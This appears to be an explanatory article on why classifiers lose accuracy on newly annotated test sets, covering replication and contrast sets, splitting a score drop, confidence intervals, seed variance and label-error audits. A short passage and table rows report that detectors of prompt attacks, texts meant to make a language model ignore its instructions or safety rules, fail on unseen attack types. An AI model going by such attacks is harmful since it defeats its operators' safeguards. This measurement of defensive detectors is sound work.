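# Why classifiers score lower on newly annotated test sets than on their standard ones

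## Standard test sets, diagnostic sets and the parts of a score drop

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter sorts emails into spam and everything else, and an image classifier may sort photographs into a thousand kinds of object. People usually build a classifier from examples rather than writing its rules by hand. Each example consists of an input, such as an email or a photograph, and a label, the class that the makers of the dataset recorded as the right answer. A learning algorithm adjusts the program until its outputs mostly match the labels. The examples used in this step form the training set.

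A classifier can match its training labels by memorising them, so a good score on the training data is weak evidence that it will classify new examples well. Dataset makers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and test the finished classifier on them. These examples are the standard test set, and published scores usually come from it. The most common score is accuracy, the share of test examples for which the classifier's output matches the recorded label. High accuracy can be misleading, because a filter that lets every comment through is 90% accurate if one comment in ten is abusive.

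Testing classifiers on data held out from training dates from the punch-card era. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes what may be its first use, by Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs. Bledsoe had 1,800 handwritten characters from 50 people. He trained a classifier on the characters from 40 of them and tested it on those from the other ten. It got about 60% of the test characters wrong.

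### Why a held-out score should carry over

Let $D$ stand for the population behind a dataset: every example that the makers could have collected by their procedure, with the labels that their annotators would have given. Suppose a classifier is right on a random example from $D$ with probability $A_D$. Each test example is then like one flip of a biased coin, and the accuracy $A_S$ on a test set $S$ of $n$ examples is the average of $n$ flips. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such averages stray from the true rate, gives

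$$P\big(|A_S - A_D| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 5,000 test examples, the chance that the measured accuracy differs from $A_D$ by three percentage points or more is below 1 in 4,000, for any classifier and any population $D$. The classifier will also label new examples from $D$ correctly at the rate $A_D$, so the held-out score is a good forecast of its accuracy on them.

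The argument holds only if the test examples are independent draws from the same population as the future data ("independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). The sample must also be fresh, meaning that nobody used it to build or choose the classifier.

A random split of one collection is the usual way to get test examples from the same population as the training data. Without one, the two sets can differ without anyone noticing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology released a set of handwritten digits in which the training examples came from Census Bureau employees and the test examples from high-school students. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups before splitting them again, as Hardt and Recht recount. A test score on MNIST therefore estimates accuracy on more digits from the same mixture of employees and students, not on digits from other sources, such as Brazilian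 bank cheques.

In an invented example, a company trains a filter to classify comments as abusive or not abusive. On a standard test set of 5,000 comments, the filter gets 4,700 right, an accuracy of 94.0%. Other people later collect and label another 1,000 comments, and the filter gets 760 of these right, or 76.0%. The score drop is a classifier's score on the standard test set minus its score on the new one, which here is 18.0 points. The error rate rises from 6% to 24%, so the filter makes four times as many mistakes per comment.

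Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, trained a detector on English posts from one dataset, OLID, and tested it on English posts from another, MLMA. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.431. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of posts the detector put in the class that belong there) and recall (the share of the class's posts that it found). A 36-point drop is ordinary for the field. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) reports that abuse classifiers in earlier studies most commonly lost 20 to 40 points of macro-F1 on a different dataset.

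### Three ways to make a diagnostic set

A diagnostic set, such as the 1,000 new comments, is a test set that somebody collects or labels separately afterward to check what a standard score means. The three ways to make one differ in how much they change at once.

The most conservative way to build a new test set is to repeat the original procedure as closely as possible, which yields a replication set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships. They drew 2,000 new images from the same parent collection, matched the mix of search keywords within each class, and had two graduate students label the images in place of the original paid labellers, using the original instructions. Every classifier still lost accuracy. The best one went from 98.4% to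 95.5%, and an older network, VGG, from 93.0% to 84.9%. They also replicated ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark, and found drops of 11 to 14 points. Later work supports the general pattern. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' essay *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, accuracies do not replicate from one dataset to another even when the datasets are similar, but the ranking of models largely does.

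Another way to build a diagnostic set is to edit examples from the standard test set. For example, someone might change the abusive comment "Nobody wants you here" to "Everybody wants you here" and update the label to match. A contrast set is a collection of examples with small edits like this, usually ones that change the right answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed the method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*.

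The remaining way is to collect data from another source. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) did this for SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. Systems answer by selecting a stretch of the passage, so this is not quite classification, but the same reasoning applies. The team collected new questions about passages from the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon product reviews, using the same crowdsourcing interface, instructions and pay as the original. They scored more than 100 systems by F1, which here measures word overlap between the system's answer and the recorded ones. The average score fell by 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon reviews.

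That experiment had two controls. Miller and colleagues built a replication set from fresh Wikipedia articles, and scores on it differed from those on the original set by only 1.5 points on average, so their procedure itself lowered scores little. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves. They lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points on the three new sources, so it is unlikely that the systems lost points on Reddit and Amazon simply because the questions there were harder or worse for everybody.

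The drop on documents from a new source also depends on the classifier. RVL-CDIP is a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco-industry litigation. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, report that classifiers trained on its page images lose up to 28 points on documents from elsewhere, while classifiers that work from the text lose 3 to 4. The drop measured for one classifier is therefore a poor guide to the drop for another.

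### Splitting the drop

Recht and colleagues give a way to divide a drop into parts. Call the diagnostic set $S'$ and the population behind it $D'$. Take the drop $A_S - A_{S'}$, then add and subtract the two population accuracies $A_D$ and $A_{D'}$:

$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_D)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_{D'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

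Their version uses error rates instead of accuracies, so a loss of accuracy is negative there and positive here. Because the equation is an identity, it holds for any classifier and any two test sets, but it can't explain a score drop until someone estimates its terms.

The adaptivity gap is the part of a score drop that comes from people choosing or tuning models by their score on the standard test set. If a team tries fifty versions of the comment filter and keeps the one that scores best on the 5,000 comments, that score partly reflects luck on those comments. The sample is no longer fresh, so $A_S$ tends to exceed $A_D$. Training directly on the test examples is the extreme case. Leakage, where test examples or near copies of them end up in the training data, is an accidental form of this, so it counts toward the adaptivity gap even if nobody tuned anything.

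The distribution gap is the part of a score drop due to a systematic difference between the populations the two test sets are drawn from. It would remain even if both sets had a million examples.

Sampling error is the part of the drop that depends on which examples happened to be drawn. In the formula, this term covers only the diagnostic set. Recht and colleagues point out that it stays small at the usual sizes, since with 10,000 examples a 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends at most about one percentage point either way. The standard test set's own sampling error is included in $A_S - A_D$, along with the effects of tuning, so a small positive "adaptivity gap" can appear even if nobody overused the test set.

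Only $A_S$ and $A_{S'}$ are observable, and for the comment filter they are 94.0 and 76.0. If the population accuracies were 92.5 and 77.0, the 18-point drop would split into 1.5, 15.5 and 1.0. If they were 88.0 and 75.0, it would split into 6.0, 13.0 and −1.0, with the last term negative because accuracy on the new sample happened to be slightly higher than on its population. Both splits fit the observed scores exactly. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to separate adaptivity from distribution for a single model, so they compared many models from a decade of research.

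The term "generalization gap" has several meanings. Recht and colleagues, and Miller and colleagues after them, use it only for the last term, the sampling error of the new test set. In learning theory it usually means the difference between a predictor's performance on its own training examples and on the population they came from, which is how Hardt and Recht define it. Common usage is broader and covers the whole drop. For example, *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, defines the gap as accuracy on familiar kinds of problem minus accuracy on unfamiliar ones. A "generalization gap of 18 points" for the comment filter would therefore be correct in the common sense but probably false by a wide margin in Recht and colleagues' sense. Using "score drop" for the whole and "sampling error" for the last term avoids the confusion.

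### What ends up inside the distribution gap

Most of the interesting causes of a drop fall into the middle term, and the formula does nothing to tell them apart.

Label errors contribute to a score drop when the two sets have them at different rates or of different kinds. A label error is a recorded label that is wrong under the dataset's own rules. These errors can lower a classifier's score, but they can also raise it if the training labels contain the same mistakes and the classifier has learned to repeat them. This has probably happened with RVL-CDIP. Larson and Leach find about 10.5% of its labels wrong, yet the best published accuracy is 98.8%. If the test pages carry wrong labels at the same rate as the rest, that model must have reproduced nearly nine in ten of them. It would lose those points on a diagnostic set with correct labels.

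Differences in annotation protocol contribute to the same part of the score drop. The protocol covers who labelled the data, what instructions, class definitions and interface they used, and how their votes were combined. Two careful teams with different protocols can label the same comment differently without either making an error. For example, in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) put three hate-speech datasets on a common yes-or-no scale. One of them, Davidson, also has a class for merely offensive tweets, which they counted as hate if at least one annotator had voted for hate. A strict majority rule would have excluded these borderline tweets, which made up 69.8% of Davidson's resulting hate examples.

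Shortcuts work differently, because they are a property of the classifier. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but is not part of what the label means. Suppose most abusive comments in the training set contain a swear word, and the filter has learned to rely on swear words. This doesn't hurt its score on the standard test set, where the pattern also holds, but it lowers the score when the new comments include polite threats and friendly swearing. The change in the comments and the filter's reliance on the shortcut cause the drop together, so it makes little sense to attribute it to either one alone.

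Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, such as new topics or harder comments. Label shift is a change in how common each class is. Concept shift is a change in which label a given input gets, typically because of a new annotation protocol. A new dataset often differs from the standard one in all three ways.

The detector of Ren and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate the parts of a score drop afterwards. The paper attributes the 36-point loss mainly to different annotation standards, which may well be right, but the experiment cannot establish it because nearly everything changed between the two datasets. MLMA's posts came from searches for words about identity groups. Ren and colleagues then counted every post with any label other than plain "normal" as offensive, including posts that annotators had marked only as fearful. As a result, 88% of the English test posts were offensive,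 whereas the two classes in the training data stood at about two to one. With that class balance, a rule that calls every test post offensive would score a macro-F1 of about 0.47, higher than the trained detector's 0.431. Some of the loss may therefore come from a cut-off that suited the old class balance, which relabelling would not fix.

### Questions about the comment filter

For the invented filter, "distribution gap" could refer to several different problems, each with a different remedy. These are the questions to ask, starting with the easiest to answer.

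1. Is the 18-point drop real, or could an unlucky draw of 1,000 comments explain part of it? Does accuracy even measure the same thing on both sets, if abuse is more common in one of them?
2. How many of the filter's 300 mistakes on the old comments and 240 on the new ones are really mistakes in the recorded labels?
3. Did the two groups of annotators work to the same definition of abuse, and combine their votes in the same way?
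4. Did the people who assembled the new set let in harder comments than the original team did?
5. Did anyone pick the filter by its score on the 5,000 standard comments, and do any of those comments, or near copies of them, also appear in the training set?
6. Does the filter depend on a shortcut, such as the presence of swear words, that fails on the new comments?
7. How many of the 18 points belong to each cause, given that the causes overlap?
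8. What is the 94.0% still good for, and in particular, would a rival filter that scored 92% on the standard test set also come out behind on the new one?

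## Measuring the drop and checking that it is real

Before looking for the causes of the comment filter's 18-point drop, a team should confirm that only the test set changed between the two scores and that the difference is larger than chance would produce.

### Scoring both sets in the same way

The simplest precaution is to run one saved copy of the classifier on both sets with the same script. People often instead compare a fresh score on the new set with a published score on the old one, which may come from different weights, settings or input cleaning. Miller and colleagues avoided this problem because every system in their study was on CodaLab, a platform that stores submissions so that others can rerun them. They tested each system on the new questions with its original weights, settings and software environment.

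Preprocessing is everything that happens to an input before it reaches the classifier, such as lowercasing a comment or shrinking a photograph. Larson and Leach found that changing only the text-recognition software used on scanned documents changed accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points.

The size of a drop also depends on the scoring rule, so a drop is hard to interpret unless the rule is reported with it. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet counts a classifier as right only if its first guess matches the label, while top-5 accuracy gives credit if the label is among its five best guesses. The best ImageNet model that Recht and colleagues tested lost 11 points on their replication set by top-1 accuracy and 6 by top-5. On the New York Times questions of Miller and colleagues, XLNet lost nearly 10 points of F1 but 40 points of exact match, which gives no credit for a partly correct answer.

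Many classifiers also compute a number for each example, such as an estimated probability of abuse, and flag the example if the number is above a decision threshold, often 0.5. Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, measured the effect of this choice on a public set of children's chest X-rays, where classifiers look for pneumonia. Replacing the 0.5 threshold with one tuned on held-back training images changed balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on sick and healthy children) by 9.0 points on average. The tuned thresholds did not transfer well to the test set, whose images differed measurably from the training images. They scored 8.3 points below the best possible threshold for that set.

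### Class balance, F1 and ranking ability

Accuracy depends on the mix of classes in the test set, so it can change even when the classifier's accuracy on each class stays the same. A filter that catches 90% of abusive comments and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has an accuracy of 92.5% if half the comments are abusive and 94.5% if one in ten is.

F1 moves the other way. For the abusive class, let $TP$ be the number of abusive comments that the filter catches, $FN$ the number it misses, and $FP$ the number of harmless comments it flags. The harmonic mean of precision and recall then works out to

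$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

In a test set of 1,000 comments, 500 of them abusive, the filter above catches 450 abusive comments and raises 25 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.92. If only 100 of the 1,000 are abusive, it catches 90 and raises 45 false alarms, and its F1 is 0.77. The change in class balance alone lowers F1 by about 15 points.

Ranking measures don't use a threshold and depend only on the order in which the classifier's numbers put the examples. The usual one is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen abusive comment gets a higher number than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perfect ranking gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5. Since AUC compares one abusive comment with one harmless comment at a time, the class mix does not affect it. Another ranking measure, average precision, sorts the comments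 from highest number to lowest and averages the precision at the position of each abusive comment. A random order gives an average precision of about the share of abusive comments, so this measure does depend on the class mix.

An audit of a popular fake-news corpus shows how much these measures can differ. The corpus contains 21,417 Reuters articles and 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, and published scores on it often exceed 0.98. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, first removed duplicates, topic tags and the name Reuters. He trained a simple linear classifier on word counts and tested it on a random 20% of the articles. For a harder test, he trained the same kind of classifier on some topics and tested it on others. Fake articles made up 46.1% of the random test set and 11.9% of the other-topics set. He repeated both experiments with DistilBERT, a small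 pretrained language model.

| Measure | Linear, random split | Linear, other topics | DistilBERT, random split | DistilBERT, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 at the classifier's own threshold | 0.9905 | 0.8067 | 0.9993 | 0.2592 |
| F1 at the best possible threshold | 0.9918 | 0.8887 | 0.9997 | 0.8023 |
| F1 with the fake share reset to 46.1% | 0.9905 | 0.9427 | 0.9993 | 0.6886 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 1.0000 | 0.8711 |
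| AUC | 0.9995 | 0.9872 | 1.0000 | 0.9654 |

The linear classifier lost 18.4 points of F1 but only 1.2 points of AUC. To see how much of the F1 loss came from class balance, Verma discarded real articles at random until 46.1% of the test set was fake again, and averaged the results over 20 such draws. This recovered 13.6 points. The remaining 4.8 points are a genuine deterioration. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.6% of real articles in the random test set, while its scores on the other topics imply a rate of about 5.5%. Because real articles far outnumbered fake ones in those topics, these false alarms made up 30% of the articles it flagged there.

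DistilBERT did much worse, and class balance explains less of the drop. It flagged nearly every fake article but also about 77% of the real ones. Its AUC was still 0.965, so it ranked articles well but had its threshold in the wrong place. The best possible threshold would have raised its F1 from 0.26 to 0.80, but finding it requires labelled articles from the new topics, which a team deploying the classifier may not have.

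Verma slightly overstates the case by attributing the linear classifier's 5.2-point drop in average precision entirely to worse ranking, since average precision also tends to fall when the positive class gets rarer. He also compares two classifiers, one for each way of splitting the corpus. But the one trained for the other-topics test scored 0.9928 on held-out articles from its own topics, so weaker training does not explain the drop.

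Sometimes a classifier ranks the new examples poorly, and then no choice of threshold helps. Verma also trained classifiers on the whole corpus and tested them on LIAR, a collection of short political statements checked by the site PolitiFact. Their AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, and none was as accurate as a rule that calls every statement true. Some of this failure may be due to length, since LIAR's statements average 18 words and the training articles about 415.

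For the comment filter, the company can calculate accuracy separately for abusive and harmless comments on each set. If both rates stay the same and only the mix differs, class balance explains the drop. Suppose the company has done this, the two sets contain nearly the same share of abuse, and the same saved filter with the same threshold produced both scores. The 18.0-point drop then needs another explanation.

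### A confidence interval for the drop

Both accuracies come from finite samples, so both carry sampling error. If the two sets are separate samples of $n$ and $n'$ independent examples, the standard error of the difference between the accuracies $A_S$ and $A_{S'}$ is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A_S(1-A_S)}{n} + \frac{A_{S'}(1-A_{S'})}{n'}},$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. For the filter,

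$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{5000} + \frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{1000}} \approx 0.0139,$$

or 1.4 points. The drop is therefore 18.0 ± 2.7 points, and an unlucky draw of comments cannot plausibly account for it.

About 94% of the variance comes from the new set, so adding more old comments would barely narrow the interval. Labelling another 1,000 new comments would narrow it to about ± 2.0 points. With only 200 new comments, it would have been ± 6.0 points, which is still narrow enough to rule out chance for the drop measured here, but not for a 5-point drop. For Recht and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model, with 10,000 old images and 2,000 new ones, the same formula gives a drop of 2.9 ± 0.9 points.

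The formula assumes that examples are independent, but in test sets they often aren't. Comments from the same thread resemble each other, so a filter that misclassifies one is likely to misclassify others. The SQuAD replication set has 7,938 questions drawn from only 48 articles. Miller and colleagues report an average interval of ± 0.6 points, which treats the questions as independent and is probably too narrow. The usual remedy is the bootstrap, which draws a new test set of the same size from the old one with replacement, recomputes the score, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the range that covers the middle 95% of results. If the examples come in clusters, the bootstrap should draw whole threads or articles. It also works for F1 and AUC, which have no equally simple formula. Vangala and colleagues used it on 618 X-rays and got intervals of about ± 2 points of AUC for each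 model, while their eight pretrained models differed by at most 2.6 points.

Contrast sets need a different calculation because each new example is an edited copy of an old one. A team should draw each original and its edited version as a pair, so that the interval reflects how the filter's answers change within pairs. Two classifiers tested on the same examples also need a paired comparison, such as McNemar's test, which uses only the examples where exactly one of them is right. Verma's two best linear classifiers had 19 such examples among 7,766 articles. One classifier was right on 11 and the other on 8, which is no evidence that either is better.

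### Variation between training runs

None of these intervals accounts for randomness in training. A random number generator, started from an arbitrary number called the seed, usually sets some of a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different classifiers, which may score nearly the same on the standard test set but very differently on a diagnostic one.

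McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to decide whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and trained on the same dataset, MNLI. They differed only in the initial weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples. On held-out MNLI examples, the 100 classifiers scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

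The team then tested them on HANS, a diagnostic set for detecting classifiers that assume one sentence implies another whenever they share words. Accuracy varied most in the category where every word of the second sentence occurs in the first, but the first does not imply the second. For example, "The teacher thanked the pilot" does not imply "The pilot thanked the teacher". Accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on this category, and from 0% to 66% on its simple swaps of subject and object. Guessing would score 50%. A researcher who trained BERT once could have found a drop of 29 points or of 79, and could not have predicted which from the standard score. Performance was reasonably consistent on the other five categories, so the variation is not a general property of diagnostic sets. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training on MNLI leaves many solutions equally attractive, and that the seed determines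 which one a run reaches.

Later work supports and extends this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up study of the same 100 classifiers, which found that those relying on word overlap and those attending to syntax occupy separate regions of the space of possible weights. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), the word error rates of six training runs of a speech-recognition model differed by 0.04 points on held-out recordings from the training corpus and by 8.57 points on another corpus.

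McCoy and colleagues also guessed that runs would vary more if researchers repeated the pretraining too. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested this on a small scale. They pretrained 278 small networks on artificial statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed, and then briefly trained each one on a new task, giving the angle between two lines joining cities. The training questions never mixed cities from the Americas with cities from elsewhere. Accuracy on questions that did mix them ranged from 7% to 50%, although the networks ended pretraining with losses within 5% of each other and the median network got 89% of the unmixed questions right. Changing the second-stage seed mattered much less. Rerunning only that stage, which is what most teams can afford, may therefore understate the variation.

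Scores on a standard test set can also vary a lot between training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs each for a smaller and a larger BERT on a paraphrase-detection task. The test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. The paper estimates that these would be 0.21 and 2.08 on an unlimited test set. So most of the smaller model's spread came from which examples happened to be in the test set, while most of the larger model's came from real differences in quality between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found the spread between runs to be about twice the sampling error, and argues that any difference between training methods has to be larger than that spread to count.

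Whether the seed matters for the comment filter depends on what the company wants to claim. If it wants to know whether the filter it has deployed does worse on the new comments, it needs only that filter's drop, 18.0 ± 2.7 points. If it wants to say that its training method produces filters that lose 18 points, it has to train more than one. If four more runs gave drops of 12, 21, 15 and 19 points, the average over the five would be 17.0, with a 95% interval of about ± 4.4 for the method's average drop. Extra runs don't reduce the sampling error, because all five filters are tested on the same comments. Verma repeated his DistilBERT experiment with five seeds to check whether the result depended on the run. The F1 on other topics averaged 0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the collapse did not come from one bad run.

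### How large reported drops are

The table below compares published drops. Three rows concern detectors of prompt attacks, texts written to make a language model ignore its instructions or its safety rules. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) left each of 17 datasets out of training in turn and tested on it. The gap in accuracy between this test and an ordinary held-out test ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 points on the six datasets that allowed the comparison. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) held out whole types of attack, and *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested detectors on data from outside their training distribution. Scores are percentages, with F1 and AUC multiplied by 100.

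| Study | Year | Kind of diagnostic set | Score | Old | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recht and colleagues | 2019 | Replication set, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, best model | 98.4 | 95.5 |
| Recht and colleagues | 2019 | Replication set, ImageNet | Top-1 accuracy, best model | 82.9 | 72.2 |
| Miller and colleagues | 2020 | SQuAD: replication set; new source (Amazon reviews) | F1, XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3; 81.7 |
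| Larson and Leach | 2026 | New source, scanned and digital documents | Accuracy, image model DiT; text model RoBERTa | 92.8; 92.5 | 71.2; 88.8 |
| Verma | 2026 | Other topics, same fake-news corpus | F1, linear classifier | 99.1 | 80.7 |
| Fomin | 2026 | Held-out datasets of prompt attacks and harmless prompts | AUC | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* | 2026 | Held-out types of prompt attack | Accuracy | 100.0 | 75.5 |
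| *False Sense of Security* | 2025 | New source, malicious prompts | Accuracy | above 98 | 15 to 99 points lower |
| Gardner and colleagues | 2020 | Contrast sets for ten language datasets | Each dataset's own measure | varies | up to 25% lower |
| McCoy and colleagues | 2019 | Examples built to defeat a word-overlap rule | Accuracy, 100 runs | 83.6–84.8 | 5–55 |

Replication sets tend to produce the smallest drops. Across all the models tested, the drops range from an average of 1.5 points on SQuAD to about 15 points for the weakest models on CIFAR-10. Data from a new source lowers scores by anywhere from a few points to nearly 30, and classifiers of malicious prompts sometimes lose almost their entire score. Sets that target a known weakness, like HANS, can lower a classifier's score below chance. The kind of set is only a rough guide to the size of the drop, though. The best ImageNet model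 lost more on a careful replication than the 3.8 points the average SQuAD system lost on newspaper articles.

Drops measured in points can also mislead when the starting scores differ. The best CIFAR-10 model lost 2.9 points and the best ImageNet model lost 10.7, but the CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the ImageNet model's rose by a factor of 1.6. In the rows for Verma, Fomin and the DeBERTa-v3 detector, the two scores come from separately trained classifiers, so the change in training data may explain part of the difference. Researchers are also probably more likely to publish a diagnostic set that lowers scores than one that doesn't, in which case the table overstates the typical drop.

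The comment filter's 18-point drop is larger than any drop on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet replication sets. If the people who collected the 1,000 new comments meant to repeat the original procedure, their comments or labels probably differ from the originals more than they intended.

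## Counting label errors in both test sets

Chance cannot explain the comment filter's 18-point drop, but wrong labels in the two test sets may explain part of it. The company has to relabel part of each set to find out how much.

### How to audit a test set

The auditors should draw comments at random from the whole test set, including those where the filter agreed with the recorded label. Rechecking the filter's mistakes alone can only raise its score, because it misses the comments where the recorded label is wrong and the filter gave the same wrong answer.

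Kertész (2021), in *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset*, used ten networks to correct the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which researchers use as the standard test set. A program changed a label when enough of the networks contradicted it, and usually deleted an image when most of them failed on it or their suggestions varied widely. This changed 3,565 labels and removed 2,471 images. The ten networks then scored 7.6 to 10.4 points higher, while four larger networks that weren't used in the cleanup gained only 2.5 to 5.2 points.

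Each auditor should label the comment from scratch, without seeing the recorded label or the filter's output, because an audit that shows the recorded label will probably undercount the errors. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), annotators who saw a proposed class accepted it too readily. Asking them without showing a proposal removed this bias but took about twice as long. In Guo's *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an annotator saw each image with its recorded label and judged whether the label was correct. On 29 control images with known answers, the annotator never rejected a correct label but accepted 4 of the 14 wrong ones.

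Auditors also need the original annotators' instructions. If the two test sets use different definitions of abuse, they should apply each definition to its own set. Otherwise they would count a difference between definitions as a mistake by one of the teams.

At least two people should label each comment independently and then settle their disagreements. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) describes an expert review of ImageNet images in which the experts agreed on 77% of images at first and discussed the rest until they reached a consensus. They spent 67 seconds per label, compared with 5 seconds for crowd workers. Some examples may remain unclear even after discussion. The simplest treatment is to report how many there are and calculate the result twice, first counting all their recorded labels as right and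 then counting them all as wrong.

The number of examples to audit depends on the error rate and on how strict a guarantee the team wants. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) set out to estimate the share of wrong labels in 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya to within two percentage points. The usual normal approximation required a random sample of 1,481 records, and a bound that holds for any sample size required 4,154. Their own method needed a median of 603. It samples more heavily from groups of records whose labels look doubtful, then weights each result by the inverse of its chance of selection to keep the estimate unbiased. Auditors can also stop as soon as the confidence interval is narrow enough. Checking an ordinary interval repeatedly and stopping in this way would make the stated confidence too high.

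Language models are not yet a good replacement for the human auditors. Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge ImageNet labels and counted a label as wrong if both rejected it. On random images, the models found 47% of the labels that human annotators had found wrong, and 68% of the labels they rejected were wrong.

### Correcting the accuracy

A team cannot correct an accuracy score from the share of wrong labels alone. It also needs to know whether the classifier gave the same wrong answers as the annotators. Lin and colleagues make a similar point about their wildlife records, where wrong labels inflated a measure of species diversity by 65%. Labelling cattle as lions can add a rare species to the list, whereas confusing two common species changes little.

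Let $r$ be the share of test examples where the recorded label is wrong and the classifier reproduces it. These count as correct answers but are mistakes. Let $c$ be the share where the recorded label is wrong and the classifier gives the right one. These count as mistakes but are correct answers. The corrected accuracy is

$$A^* = A - r + c.$$

When a test example is mislabeled and there are only two classes, a classifier that predicts a different class from the label is always right. With more classes, its prediction can also be wrong, and in that case correcting the label does not change the measured accuracy.

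Suppose auditors relabel a random 1,000 of the 5,000 standard comments and all 1,000 new ones. In the standard sample they find 30 wrong labels, and the filter's predictions match 20 of them and differ from 10. In the new set they find 60 wrong labels, and the filter's predictions match 10 and differ from 50.

| | Standard test set | New comments |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the recorded labels | 94.0 | 76.0 |
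| Wrong labels that the filter reproduces | − 2 | − 1 |
| Wrong labels that the filter contradicts | + 1 | + 5 |
| Corrected accuracy | 93.0 | 80.0 |

The drop shrinks from 18.0 to 13.0 points because the standard score was one point too high and the new score was four points too low. The filter appeared to make 240 mistakes on the new comments. Of those, 50 were correct answers, but 10 answers that seemed correct were mistakes, so it got 200 comments wrong.

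The correction adds some uncertainty because the auditors checked only a fifth of the standard comments. The corrected drop is 13.0 ± 2.8 points, compared with a margin of ± 2.7 before the correction. If the auditors had checked only 200 of the new comments, the margin would be about ± 4.1.

### Why classifiers reproduce wrong labels

Annotators sometimes click the wrong button, which produces unpredictable label errors. A good classifier's predictions differ from most of these wrong labels, so the errors lower its score on any test set.

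Errors with a pattern can raise the score instead, as they probably do on RVL-CDIP. Suppose the original annotators often marked comments as abusive when they quoted an insult to complain about it, although the instructions said that quoting is not abuse. They also labelled the training comments, so the filter has learned to flag quoted insults. If such comments make up 2% of both sets, the filter gains two points on the standard set, where the recorded labels match its predictions, and loses two on a new set with correct labels, although it flags them in both. The new annotators also make errors, but these errors were not in the training data, and the filter's predictions mostly disagree with them. That is why it reproduces two-thirds of the wrong labels in the standard set but only a sixth of those in the new one.

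Software that looks for label errors with a model trained on those labels has the same weakness. Larson and Leach report that it found only 10.5 to 22.8% of the wrong labels in RVL-CDIP.

### The 2021 survey of ten test sets

Northcutt and colleagues made the first systematic count of label errors across widely used test sets, examining ten that covered images, text and sound. They used a method called confident learning, which compares a classifier's predictions with the recorded labels, estimates how often each class gets mistaken for each other class, and flags the examples most likely to be mislabeled. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed only a sample. An example counted as a label error if fewer than three of the five agreed with the recorded label. Averaged over the datasets, the workers confirmed 51% of the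 flagged examples as errors.

The estimated error rates averaged at least 3.3%. They ranged from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches. The rate was 0.5% for CIFAR-10, 2.9% for IMDB's film reviews, and 5.8% for ImageNet.

These figures are minimums because they include only errors among the examples that the software flagged. To estimate how many it had missed, the experts reviewed about a thousand unflagged ImageNet images and found problems with 16% of them. Since 89% of ImageNet's images were unflagged, this raised the estimate for the whole set from 6% to about 20%.

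However, more than half of the problems among the unflagged images involve pictures that show both the recorded class and another class, so their labels are incomplete rather than wrong. The same expert review implies an error rate of about 9% if only pictures that do not show the recorded class count as errors.

The survey also found signs that stronger classifiers reproduce more of the wrong labels. For 1,428 ImageNet images, the crowd workers agreed on a replacement label. Against the original labels of these images, a large network called NASNet scored best of 34 networks, and against the replacements it came 29th. The much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. (On the full test set, the order of the networks hardly changed.)

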